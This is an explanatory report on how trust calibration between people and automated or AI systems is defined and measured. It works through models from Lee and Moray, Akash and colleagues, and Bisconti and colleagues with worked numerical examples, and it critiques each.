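# Formal measures of trust calibration between human expectations and AI behaviour

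## What calibrated trust means

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an automated system and how trustworthy the system is. The idea comes from human factors, the branch of engineering and psychology that studies how people work with machines. It dates from the 1980s, when computers were taking over more of the control of aircraft, ships and factories, and researchers now apply it to chatbots, diagnostic software and other AI systems. A formal measure of trust calibration expresses the match as a number. It requires a figure for what the person expects of the system, a figure for what the system actually does (the reference value), and a rule for comparing the two.

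Poor matches between trust and an automated system's capabilities have contributed to accidents. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control as it crashed the aircraft. It also describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust can also be a problem. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the benefit.

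### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a feeling, a decision or an act, and the research literature has the same ambiguity. In one of its two dominant definitions, from Lee and See, trust is a person's attitude that a system will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. A person has no need to trust a machine if they can check every answer at a glance, or if they will lose nothing when an answer is wrong.

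The other definition comes from research on people in organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. They separate this willingness from acting on it. A supervisor who is willing to let an employee handle a major account takes a risk only on handing it over.

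The disagreement is largely about what the word "trust" should refer to. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude, while Mayer and colleagues treat it as an intention. Lee and See prefer the earlier stage because intentions and behaviour also depend on workload, self-confidence and whether there is time to switch the machine on. A researcher who calls the behaviour "trust" will therefore attribute effects to trust that have other causes.

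Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, connect the two definitions with the example of a driver who says the car's navigation system picks the best route at rush hour but takes the usual road anyway. On their account, the driver weighs a judgement of how good the system is against a judgement of what will probably happen without it, and only the result is trust in Mayer's sense. They would keep the word "trust" for that result and rename Lee and See's attitude "perceived trustworthiness". Much of the work on calibration follows Lee and See, and this report also uses "trust" for the attitude. It uses "perceived trustworthiness" for the belief beneath that attitude, which is how far a person thinks the system deserves trust. Researchers often measure that belief by asking for an expectation, meaning a prediction of what the system will do, ideally as a probability of success.

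Trustworthiness is a property of the system, the degree to which it deserves trust for a given task. The task must be specified because, as Mayer and colleagues argue, the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" A person with great technical skill may be hopeless with an important customer. They trace the trustworthiness of people to ability, benevolence and integrity. For machines, Lee and See use a parallel set of grounds: performance (what the system does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why its designers built it). Performance is by far the easiest of these to quantify, and a measure that uses a success rate as its reference value leaves out process and purpose.

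*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure these concepts, distinguishes the performance a system demonstrates in specific situations from its actual trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is harder to determine, for example because an interface may not show everything the system can do. A reference value based on performance is therefore a success rate measured on a particular set of tasks under particular conditions.

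Reliance is what the person does with the system, such as following its advice or handing it a task. It often accompanies trust, but people can also rely on a system they do not trust. Students in the think-aloud sessions and interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more, because it was easy to reach and anonymous, and asking it had no social drawbacks. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) adds other reasons for using a distrusted system, including an employer's orders and the lack of any alternative.

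Trust and reliance can also change by different amounts after a system makes mistakes. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies. Only one, a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to AI errors. Participants' trust ratings fell modestly, and their reliance fell by less. One experiment is weak evidence for a general rule, but it shows that a drop in trust ratings does not guarantee an equal drop in reliance.

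*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but that studies measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often a user goes along with an AI's predictions. This count is a fair measure of reliance, but it works as a measure of trust only if nothing besides trust affected whether the user relied on the system.

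### Misuse, disuse and the case for calibration

The standard terms for inappropriate reliance come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance, in which the operator stops monitoring the machine properly or lets its output bias a decision. Disuse is neglect of a machine that would have helped. Their third term, abuse, describes designers and managers automating a function without regard for the effects on the people who must work alongside it. They note that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

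Parasuraman and Riley say that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a warning system catches 99% of real faults and goes off wrongly in only 1% of normal checks, and a real fault occurs once in 10,000 checks. Over those 10,000 checks, it will sound about a hundred false alarms and one true one. An operator could reasonably learn to ignore the alarms, and would then probably miss the real fault.

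Misuse and disuse call for opposite remedies, so a designer who only tries to make people trust a machine more will reduce disuse but increase misuse. In a 1987 paper on trust between humans and machines and the design of decision aids, Bonnie Muir had already made the calibration of trust an aim of design and recommended several ways to achieve it. Designers should help users perceive how trustworthy the machine is by training them in how it works and making its decisions easier to interpret. They should tell users where its limits lie, so that users judge it by a realistic standard. Users should have more authority over which jobs go to the machine. Trainers should find out where a particular user's beliefs about the machine are wrong and correct them.

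*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of the experimental literature, defines trust as calibrated when perceived trustworthiness matches actual trustworthiness. Measuring calibration therefore requires knowing how trustworthy the system is. The survey excluded studies that only compared users' trust with and without an explanation from the system, because nobody can judge whether a rise in trust is good or bad without knowing whether the system deserved it. Of more than 1,000 papers, 96 met the criteria, and all of them reported online or laboratory studies rather than field studies.

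Some authors hold that trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it, which would rule out a user whose trust matches that trustworthiness only by luck.

### The hundred-task example

Suppose an assistant handles 100 tasks for one user. It gets 95% of the 80 routine tasks right (76) and 40% of the 20 unusual ones (8), for 84 successes overall. The user has a good sense of this overall record and expects an 84% chance of success on every task. Working alone, the user would get 70% of tasks of either kind right.

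The expectation error is the expected success rate minus the actual one, so a positive figure means that the user expected too much.

| Tasks | Number | Assistant is right on | User expects | Expectation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80 | 95% (76 tasks) | 84% | −11 points |
| Unusual | 20 | 40% (8 tasks) | 84% | +44 points |
| All | 100 | 84% (84 tasks) | 84% | 0 points |

This user's expectations are wrong on all hundred tasks. The user undertrusts the assistant by 11 points on each of the eighty routine tasks and overtrusts it by 44 points on each of the twenty unusual ones. The average error in the bottom row is zero only because these errors happen to cancel, with totals of −880 and +880. Later sections test which of their measures detect this problem on the same hundred tasks.

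The user's own score of 70% matters because the user is choosing between relying on the assistant and working alone. A user who expects the assistant to score 84% will sensibly hand over every task. This is the right decision on the routine tasks, and the 11 points of undertrust do no harm there, since 84% and 95% are both above 70%. On the unusual tasks it is misuse, because the assistant's 40% is well below the user's 70%.

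Wisniewski and colleagues object to defining appropriate trust by comparing perceived with actual trustworthiness, because such a definition leaves out what the person believes about the alternative. A second user might know both of the assistant's success rates exactly, 95% and 40%, but lack self-confidence and expect to get only 30% right alone. This user's expectations of the assistant are correct, yet the unusual tasks still go to the assistant. Wisniewski and colleagues would instead call trust appropriate when the person makes the choice that the real odds favour. The objection is sound as far as decisions go, but calibration is still useful. Somebody who wants to correct a bad decision needs to know which belief produced it, and here a measure of calibration would at least rule out the user's beliefs about the assistant as the cause.

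### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three properties to describe how well trust matches capability, because a single comparison of the two would miss a good deal. They plot the first two properties on a graph, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Calibration is closeness to the diagonal, where trust equals capability. Points above the line represent overtrust, which may lead to misuse. Points below it represent what Lee and See call distrust and later authors more often call undertrust, which may lead to disuse.

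Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. It is poor when a wide range of capability corresponds to a narrow range of trust. The user in the hundred-task example has no resolution, because the assistant's success rate differs by 55 points between the two kinds of task and the user expects the same rate for both. A second user who expects 75% on routine tasks and 20% on unusual ones is poorly calibrated, being 20 points too pessimistic on each, but their expectations differ by the same 55 points as the assistant's performance. This user only needs to learn that the assistant is better than they expect, whereas the first user needs to learn that there are two kinds of task.

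Low resolution may be common. Yang and Hölttä-Otto asked people to memorise images and then pick them out from a pool of similar ones, with advice from an automated aid that was very reliable for some participants and much less so for others. Robohub reported that people tended to undertrust the highly reliable aid and overtrust the highly unreliable one. Trust therefore varied less than reliability, which is the pattern of poor resolution on Lee and See's graph. But each participant used only one kind of aid, so the result compares groups and does not show that any one person failed to notice a change. Inexperience could also explain part of the pattern, because newcomers may start from a middling guess. Trust did match reliability more closely as participants gained experience with the aid.

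The remaining property, specificity, is how closely trust is tied to particular parts of a system or particular times. A person with high functional specificity holds a separate level of trust for each function or mode of a system, rather than one level for the whole. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes over time. If an overnight update makes the assistant worse at unusual tasks, a user with high temporal specificity trusts it less the next day, while a user with low temporal specificity responds only to the long-run trend. Lee and See also include changes in the situation. A driver-assistance system that works well in sunshine may work badly in fog, so a driver's trust should drop when the fog comes down, before anything has gone wrong.

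Resolution and specificity are easy to confuse because a person must distinguish two kinds of task to trust them differently. But specificity does not guarantee resolution. A user might distinguish the two kinds and still expect similar performance on both, such as 86% on one and 82% on the other.

These properties limit what a simple questionnaire can reveal. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, criticises much empirical work for still measuring trust as one overall self-report, although calibration is a relation between trust and something else. If a researcher asks the user in the example a single question at the end of the day, the user will answer with something like "84%", which is correct. The researcher can find the errors of 11 and 44 points only by asking about the two kinds of task separately, which requires knowing beforehand that the division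 matters. Language model researchers face a similar difficulty, and they report discrimination scores (how well someone tells right answers from wrong ones) alongside calibration error.

### Being wrong and being unsure

Two people can hold the same expectation with different degrees of certainty. Both may expect the assistant to succeed on 84% of tasks, one after watching it do five hundred and the other after reading a review. The second would not be surprised by a success rate of 60% or 95%. Their expectation errors are identical, and they differ only in uncertainty, meaning how unsure each is of their own estimate. A run of failures should change the second person's mind faster than the first's.

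The two quantities can vary independently. The assistant gets 40% of unusual tasks right. One person might be convinced that the figure is 84%, an error of 44 points, and see no need to check its work. Another might guess 40%, with no error, but check everything because the guess could be far off. A measure based only on expectation error ranks the second person above the first, which seems correct, but it would give the second person the same perfect score as someone who knew the 40% figure from long experience.

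Uncertainty in this sense is also separate from how often the system fails. Someone who knows that a coin is fair can be sure that the chance of heads is 50% but still cannot predict the next toss. Similarly, a user can be certain that the assistant fails on three in five unusual tasks without knowing which ones.

The mathematics can easily obscure this distinction. Wisniewski and colleagues represent a person's beliefs about a system as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as arriving at work early or late. A wide distribution might mean that the driver knows the navigation system is erratic, or that the driver has hardly used it. If the only outcomes are right and wrong, the distribution reduces to a single probability, which is 84% for both the veteran and the newcomer and so doesn't show the difference between them. To detect that difference, a researcher has to ask for more,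 such as the range in which each thinks the true success rate lies.

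## Trust ratings over time in the pasteurisation plant experiments

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray asked people to run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant and rate their trust in it after every trial. Repeated ratings can show how trust changes when a machine starts to fail, which a single questionnaire cannot. Lee and Moray fitted equations to these changes, and many later models of trust in automation build on those equations.

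### The plant and its faults

The plant had two pumps and a heater, and operators could run each by hand or leave it on automatic. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) gives the schedule of the 1992 experiment as 10 training trials and then 50 experimental trials, spread over three days. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) reports that operators rated their trust from 1 to 10 at the end of each trial. The plant's efficiency, measured as its output divided by its input, influenced the ratings, as did whether a fault had occurred.

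Ratings rose slowly while a pump worked reliably, then fell sharply after trials 26 and 40. Lewis, Sycara and Walker report in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that when faults continued from trial to trial, trust reached its lowest point only after six trials, then recovered gradually even though the faults continued. Trust fell further and took longer to recover after large faults than after small ones, which hardly affected it.

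According to Lewis and colleagues, this line of research also found that when part of a plant failed, operators came to distrust other functions that the same subsystem controlled, but not independent subsystems. Their trust had some of what Lee and See call functional specificity.

### An equation for the ratings

An ordinary regression can predict each rating from the plant's efficiency on that trial and the presence of a fault. Lee and Moray tried this, but such a model has no memory. It would return trust to normal as soon as the fault cleared. They therefore moved to a time-series model, in which earlier trials also count. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues write it as follows:

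T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is the trust rating on trial t, and T(t−1) is the rating on the trial before. The constant φ₁ sets how much of the old rating carries over. P is the plant's performance, and A₁ is its weight in the rating. F marks a fault, and its weight A₂ is negative if faults lower trust. The constants φ₂ and φ₃ adjust the lingering effects of the previous trial's performance and fault. The last term, a(t), is random noise.

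In a hypothetical example, 60% of the old rating carries over to the next trial, and a fault lowers the rating by 2 points at once and by another 0.4 points on the next trial. After a single fault, with performance unchanged, the rating is 2 points below its usual level, then 1.6, 0.96, 0.58 and 0.35 points below it on the following trials. Because 60% of each shortfall carries over, the operator's trust takes several trials to recover even though the pump has worked perfectly since the fault.

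If the fault persists, the same numbers put trust 2 points below normal, then 3.6, 4.56 and 5.14, approaching a floor 6 points below. This fits the slow decline that Lee and Moray observed, but not the recovery that came while the faults continued, because the fault terms can only lower trust to the floor and hold it there. In this equation, a lasting recovery has to come from better performance, which operators would achieve if they learned to work around a faulty pump.

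Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model treats trust as a simple weighted sum without justification, and that its performance and fault terms are specific to this experiment. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), a Bayesian model that infers trust from a robot's record of successes and failures predicted people's ratings better than this model did.

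### Self-confidence as a rival to trust

An operator who moderately trusts an automatic pump may still run it by hand if they think they can do the job better. Lee and Moray therefore asked operators to rate their self-confidence in manual control as well. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee's 1992 doctoral dissertation, describes four experiments on the plant. In the second, trust and self-confidence together corresponded to how operators divided the work between themselves and the automatic controllers.

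The equation for this choice appeared in 1994. With U for the percentage of automatic control, SC for self-confidence and B for the operator's individual bias, it reads:

U(t) = φU(t−1) + w₁[T(t) − SC(t)] + w₂B + a(t)

Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023) call the idea behind it the "confidence vs. trust" hypothesis in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*. Under this hypothesis, people use the automation when they trust it more than themselves and take over when they trust it less. The user in the hundred-task example expects more of the assistant than of working alone, so by this rule they would hand over every task, including the unusual ones.

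In Lee's second experiment, a time-series model based on trust, self-confidence, individual biases and past use explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the plant's three automatic controllers. These figures are high for a model of human choices, but trust and self-confidence do not account for all of the explained variance. An operator who leaves a pump on automatic all day, for example, is easy to predict from past use alone. The third experiment replicated the result under different fault conditions and showed that the individual biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes to automation. In the fourth, operators checked automation more often when they distrusted it.

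Habit could be dangerous. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, looked at what operators did before severe accidents in the simulated plant. Operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances affected their manual control. The others stayed with manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure. This behaviour fits a rule that simply compares trust with self-confidence only if the operators' self-confidence survived the disturbances, or if something other than the comparison kept them from switching.

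Later evidence on the rule is mixed. Lewis and colleagues cite work in which the difference between trust and self-confidence was the only predictor of reliance on automation, but also a study with a higher level of automation that did not get similar results. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied on a signal detection system although they trusted it less than themselves. Other research suggests that operators with high trust and high self-confidence tend to prefer more automation. The difference between the two ratings cannot capture this preference, because it is near zero whether both are high or both are low. Williams and colleagues built a model that treats these combinations separately and fitted it to data from 340 people playing a game with automated assistance. Its predictions agreed with the exceptions to the rule. The difference between trust and self-confidence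 is therefore useful for a first guess about reliance, but the level of each also matters.

### How expectations entered the models

Lee and Moray's trust equation includes the plant's behaviour and the operator's feelings about it, but not the operator's expectations. Bonnie Muir had defined trust in terms of expectation, and in a 1994 paper modelled it as the sum of three expectations: that the natural and moral order will persist, that the machine will perform competently, and that it will meet its responsibilities. Muir also proposed a version in which the three could have different weights and affect one another. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the components of such models are hard to measure.

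Experiments have not settled which beliefs about a machine matter most to trust at each stage of use. Muir and Moray's 1996 study of a simulated pasteuriser found that trust developed first from faith in the machine, then from its dependability and finally from its predictability. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

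In Gao and Lee's 2006 model, trust follows a person's belief about what the automation can do. At each step, trust moves part of the way from its old level towards that belief. If the fraction is one fifth, a person whose trust stands at 84 and who now believes the automation is right only 40% of the time will drop to 75.2. Self-confidence follows the person's belief about their own ability in the same way. The person switches between automatic and manual control only once the gap between trust and self-confidence passes a threshold, so a small change in trust may not change their behaviour.

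Akash, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic modeling of trust in human-machine interactions*, gave expectation a term of its own. They collected data from 581 people on their trust in a sensor that detects obstacles. The main equation of their model, as Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues set it out, is:

T(n+1) − T(n) = αₑ[E(n) − T(n)] + α_c[CT(n) − T(n)] + α_b[BX(n) − T(n)]

Three values influence trust here. E is the latest experience with the system. CT is cumulative trust, an average of past trust that gives recent levels more weight. BX is expectation bias, the expectation a person brings to the interaction, which stays fixed throughout. Each bracket is the distance from current trust to one of these values, and each α sets the fraction of that distance by which trust moves in one step. CT also moves towards current trust by γ[T(n) − CT(n)] at each step, so a larger γ makes older trust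 lose weight in the average faster.

Suppose the user from the hundred-task example starts with trust, cumulative trust and expectation bias all at 84. A success scores 100 and a failure scores 0. For illustration, αₑ and γ are 0.2, and α_c and α_b are 0.1. The assistant fails once and then succeeds twice.

| Outcome | Pull of experience | Pull of cumulative trust | Pull of expectation bias | Trust afterwards |
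|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | −16.80 | 0 | 0 | 67.20 |
| Success | +6.56 | +1.68 | +1.68 | 77.12 |
| Success | +4.58 | +0.35 | +0.69 | 82.74 |

One failure lowers this user's trust by 16.8 points, and two successes do not quite restore it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports the same asymmetry from earlier experiments, in which failures changed trust much more than successes did. People may be especially sensitive to bad news, but the equation produces an asymmetry without assuming that. A starting trust of 84 is 84 points from the value for a failure and only 16 from the value for a success, so a failure changes trust more even though αₑ is the same for both.

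Because the expectation bias is fixed in this model, trust settles over a long run of tasks around a weighted average of the system's success rate and the bias. With the values above, experience has twice the weight of the bias, so a user who starts out expecting 96% from an assistant that is right 84% of the time will settle at about 88% and remain 4 points too high. The model assumes a constant bias and does not derive it, so whether real people's bias persists in this way is an empirical question. The assumption is more plausible for a short laboratory session than for a year of use.

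Akash and colleagues report a goodness of fit of about 80% for the general population, but the model may not fit every individual as well. A later paper from the same project, *Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust During Human-Machine Interactions*, found that national culture and gender had significant effects. American participants trusted less than Indian participants and reacted more strongly when the system missed something. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues note that the model also needs people to keep answering questions about their trust, so it cannot predict trust from behaviour alone.

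Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) instead fit a separate model to each person. Their equations describe how trust, perceived risk and mental workload change during a continuous drive. In the model, the driver starts or stops relying on the automation when these cross certain thresholds. They estimated the model's 12 parameters for only 16 people, using each driver's reliance and occasional self-reports.

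### Drivers who knew that a malfunction might come

If expectations matter, a failure that people have been warned about should reduce their trust less than one that surprises them. Researchers at Ulm University in Germany tested this in two driving-simulator experiments, published in 2019. The simulated car drove itself along a motorway and overtook other vehicles while the driver played a game on a tablet. After each overtaking, the researchers paused the drive and asked the driver to rate their trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

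The first experiment had 31 participants, and 16 of them experienced a malfunction halfway through. Average trust in this group fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then rose to 5.74 after the next manoeuvre. By the end, the two groups did not differ significantly.

The other experiment, with 47 participants, added the warning. About half learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could interfere with the car's sensors and trigger an emergency safe mode. They also experienced a malfunction during practice. The rest heard only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. About half of each group then experienced a malfunction during the actual drive.

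| Group | Participants | Trust before | Trust just after | Trust one manoeuvre later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction, no explanation | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction, explanation | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| No malfunction, no explanation | 13 | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| No malfunction, explanation | 11 | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 |

Trust fell by 0.47 points among the surprised drivers and by 0.08 among the informed drivers. It fell by 0.12 at the same point among informed drivers who had no malfunction, so the malfunction seems to have had almost no effect on the informed group's trust. The explanation also did not noticeably lower trust before the drive, when the average was 5.19 among those who had heard it and 5.33 among those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

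This is encouraging but not strong evidence that expectation affects trust. The groups were tiny. Trust dipped and recovered significantly among the surprised drivers and did not dip significantly among the informed ones, but the researchers did not test whether the two patterns differed. The informed drivers had also practised with a malfunction, so the explanation was not the only difference between the groups. The earlier experiment partly addresses this problem. All its participants had met an unexplained malfunction in practice, and trust still dropped by 0.63 points when another occurred, so practice alone probably does not prevent the drop.

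This result is hard to reconcile with the equation of Akash and colleagues. Both groups had about the same trust when the malfunction began, and both had the same experience. With the other terms equal, the equation predicts a smaller loss of trust for the informed drivers only if they have the *higher* expectation bias, as if a warning about malfunctions had made them expect more of the car. A more natural explanation is that drivers judge an event by how far it departs from what they expected. An announced malfunction would then disappoint them less, and might even confirm that the manual was right. A model could capture this by updating trust based on the expectation error instead of the raw outcome.

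### Whether the rating is the right one

All these models predict the next rating, but even an accurate prediction doesn't show whether that rating is too high or too low. The pasteurisation operators who regained trust while the faults continued may have learned to keep the plant running despite a bad pump, which would justify their trust. Or they may have become used to the faults and stopped worrying about them. The ratings are compatible with either explanation. Lee and Moray recorded the plant's efficiency, which could have served as a reference value, but their equation treats it as a cause of trust, not as a standard for it. It is also unclear what efficiency would make a rating of 7 out of 10 correct.

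The same problem arises with the informed drivers in Ulm. Their trust stayed steady through a malfunction, which was appropriate if the car deserved a rating of about 5.7, but their trust was too high if it deserved 3. Nobody can work out from one staged malfunction how often such a car would fail on a real motorway.

On the hundred tasks, the user's trust in the model from Akash and colleagues would hover around 84, the assistant's overall success rate. The model has one level of trust for all tasks, so it cannot represent a user who trusts the assistant on routine tasks and doubts it on unusual ones. The drop in trust after a failure can also make calibration worse. Twelve of the assistant's 16 failures are on unusual tasks, but if the tasks come in random order, the task after a failure is usually routine. The assistant gets 95% of routine tasks right. Because the failure has just lowered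 the user's trust from 84 to about 67, undertrust on the routine task grows from 11 points to 28.

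## A formula built on expected and observed behaviour

The pasteurisation models contain no standard for judging a trust rating. *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness* (Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues, 2024) includes one in its formula. The formula gives an AI system one score for the qualities it has and another for how trustworthy it looks to an observer, and the final result depends on the gap between the two. The observer's score depends on how far the system's behaviour departed from what the observer expected. The proposal is purely theoretical, so it can be judged only by its argument and by the results its equations give when numbers are put into them.

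### From the ISO definition to a mental model

The argument starts from a technical report on AI that two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, published in May 2020. The report defines trustworthiness as "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", according to arc42's summary, *ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020*. Stakeholders are the people with an interest in the system, such as the doctor and the patient when software suggests a diagnosis. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary for systems of all kinds, has the same definition.

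Bisconti and colleagues paraphrase the ISO definition of trustworthiness, replacing "ability" with "attribute". They reason that a system could have an ability with nobody around, whereas an observer has to assign an attribute, so trustworthiness always involves two parties. They also drop the word "verifiable" without explaining why. The ISO wording requires that somebody can verify that a diagnostic system meets expectations before it counts as trustworthy. Without that requirement, the system could count as trustworthy just because patients are satisfied with it, even if they can't tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one.

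The paper defines expecting something as having a mental model of what the system should do to reach a goal, without being entirely sure that it will. People expect a dishwasher to clean the dishes, but they do not "expect" a dropped pen to fall in this sense, because they are certain it will.

The main example is a robot pouring water into a glass. The observer forms a mental model of the pouring from the robot's appearance, earlier encounters with it and knowledge of how people usually pour. If the robot's movements fit the model, the observer feels little uncertainty, infers that the robot has the qualities the job requires, and predicts that the water will end up in the glass. If the robot moves awkwardly, uncertainty rises and the observer withholds trust, perhaps before any water has spilled. People expect humanlike movement from a humanlike robot, so the same jerky motion reduces trust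 in it more than in a mechanical arm.

This is a plausible account of first impressions, but smooth movement is only a proxy for competence. A robot that moves jerkily might never spill, and an observer who has watched it fill fifty glasses cleanly has good reason to be confident about the next one. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that the qualities a system needs may differ from those it needs to display.

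### Transparency, agency locus and human oversight

The emphasis on uncertainty comes from uncertainty reduction theory, which Berger and Calabrese proposed in 1975 to explain how strangers get to know each other. Two people who have just met know little about each other's attitudes and beliefs, so neither can predict or explain what the other will do. The theory holds that people naturally want to reduce this uncertainty and gather information to do so. *Trust in AI*, a December 2023 workshop paper by Aquilino, Bisconti and Marchetti, applies the theory to people who meet an unfamiliar AI system. It identifies three features that should affect the user's uncertainty and, through it, the user's trust. The 2024 formula uses the same three features.

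Transparency is how much the user learns about the system, such as where its data come from or how often it is right. Information should make the system easier to predict, but the evidence that it raises trust is mixed. Bisconti and colleagues cite one study in which too much information lowered trust and another in which users trusted an AI more without an explanation. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 studies, reports that explanations increased clinicians' trust in an automated diagnosis but reduced their reliance on it. Explanations had no effect on police officers, who trusted recommendations that agreed with their own judgement.

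More trust is also not always better. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. Explanations improved the students' decisions when the algorithm was right and worsened them when it was wrong, as would happen if explanations made the students more willing to follow any advice.

Agency locus is the source of the rules that a system follows. It is external if people programmed the rules and internal if the machine learned them from data. In theory, users can make sense of human-made rules by imagining how a person would decide, but find learned rules alien. Liu tested this in *In AI We Trust?* with a tool for detecting fake news. Participants felt less like they were dealing with another person when the machine had learned its own rules, and feeling more like they were dealing with a person was associated with lower uncertainty and higher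 trust. But the 2025 review describes a study in which people trusted a fake-news detector more if they thought it could work more autonomously. Some users may see independence from people as a sign of competence, while others see it as a sign of unpredictability.

Human oversight means that a person checks the system's output and can filter it. Bisconti and colleagues expect this to reassure users, who find a person easier to predict than a machine. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports that a clinician's presence made people 18.4% more likely to choose an AI-assisted visit. This supports the claim that oversight matters, but not necessarily that predictability is the reason, since patients may just want someone to catch the machine's mistakes. Accuracy, which is not among the three features, mattered more to them than any other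 attribute.

The formula also allows for differences between users. Some people are generally more trusting than others, and personality may affect how well a person tolerates surprises. Bisconti and colleagues call these characteristics mediators, but "moderators", the term in the 2023 paper, fits better. A mediator is a step between cause and effect, and adding human oversight to a system does not change the user's personality, which could only affect how strongly the user responds to the oversight.

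### The equations

The formula has a main equation and three equations that supply its inputs:

T = 1 / (1 + |Tᵢ − Tₚ|)

Tᵢ = Q / Q_total

Tₚ = [B / φ(L, A, H, M)] × u

u = exp(−γ |B − φ(L, A, H)|)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | Overall trustworthiness |
| Tᵢ | Intrinsic trustworthiness, the share of the required qualities that the system has |
| Q, Q_total | The qualities the system has, and all those the task requires |
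| Tₚ | Perceived trustworthiness |
| B | The behaviour that the observer sees, as the observer perceives it |
| φ (phi) | The behaviour that the observer expects |
| L, A, H | Level of transparency, agency locus and human oversight |
| M | The user's propensity to trust and personality |
| u | "Perceived uncertainty" |
| γ (gamma) | A constant that sets how strongly a mismatch between B and φ affects u |

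The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts, not its direction. The function exp(−x) equals 1 when x is zero and shrinks towards zero as x grows, so u is 1 when behaviour matches expectation exactly and falls as the two diverge.

Bisconti and colleagues do not say how to calculate φ from transparency, agency locus and oversight. They also include M in φ in the third equation but leave it out in the fourth. Anyone using the formula must therefore measure expected behaviour directly and use the same figure in both places, as the examples below do.

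Suppose the water-pouring robot has four of the five qualities it needs, so Tᵢ is 0.8. On a scale from 0 to 1, the observer expected behaviour worth 1 and saw behaviour worth 0.8. With γ set to 1, the calculation has three steps:

1. The mismatch is 0.2, so u = exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.819.
2. Perceived trustworthiness is Tₚ = (0.8 / 1) × 0.819 ≈ 0.655.
3. The gap between 0.8 and 0.655 is 0.145, so T = 1 / 1.145 ≈ 0.87.

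If the observer uses a ten-point scale instead, the same opinions become an expectation of 10 and an observation of 8. The ratio is still 0.8, but the mismatch is now 2 instead of 0.2. This reduces u to 0.135, Tₚ to 0.108 and T to 0.59, even though only the units have changed.

A researcher could cancel the change by reducing γ to 0.1, but the paper gives no value for γ and no procedure for finding one. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both studies use the same scale and the same γ. The same problem arises when researchers count behaviours. An observer who sees four of five expected behaviours gives the robot a T of 0.66. If the researcher divides each behaviour into two smaller ones, the observer sees eight of ten, and T is again 0.59.

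The measure of intrinsic trustworthiness has a different weakness in that it counts every quality equally. The robot with four qualities out of five scores 0.8 whether it lacks a little flexibility or has no gripper. Bisconti and colleagues say that researchers have not agreed on which qualities an AI system needs and that the list will differ for each use. Even with a complete list, the qualities would need weights before the share a system has could indicate how well it works.

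### Trustworthiness or calibration

T is 1 whenever intrinsic and perceived trustworthiness are equal, however low they are. If a system has none of the qualities it needs and its observer has no trust in it, both values are zero and the system gets a perfect score. This is reasonable for a measure of calibration, because the observer has judged the system correctly. But it makes no sense for a measure of trustworthiness, which is what T's name suggests it is. A hospital that bought software by its T score could choose a useless product that doctors don't trust over a good one that they slightly underrate.

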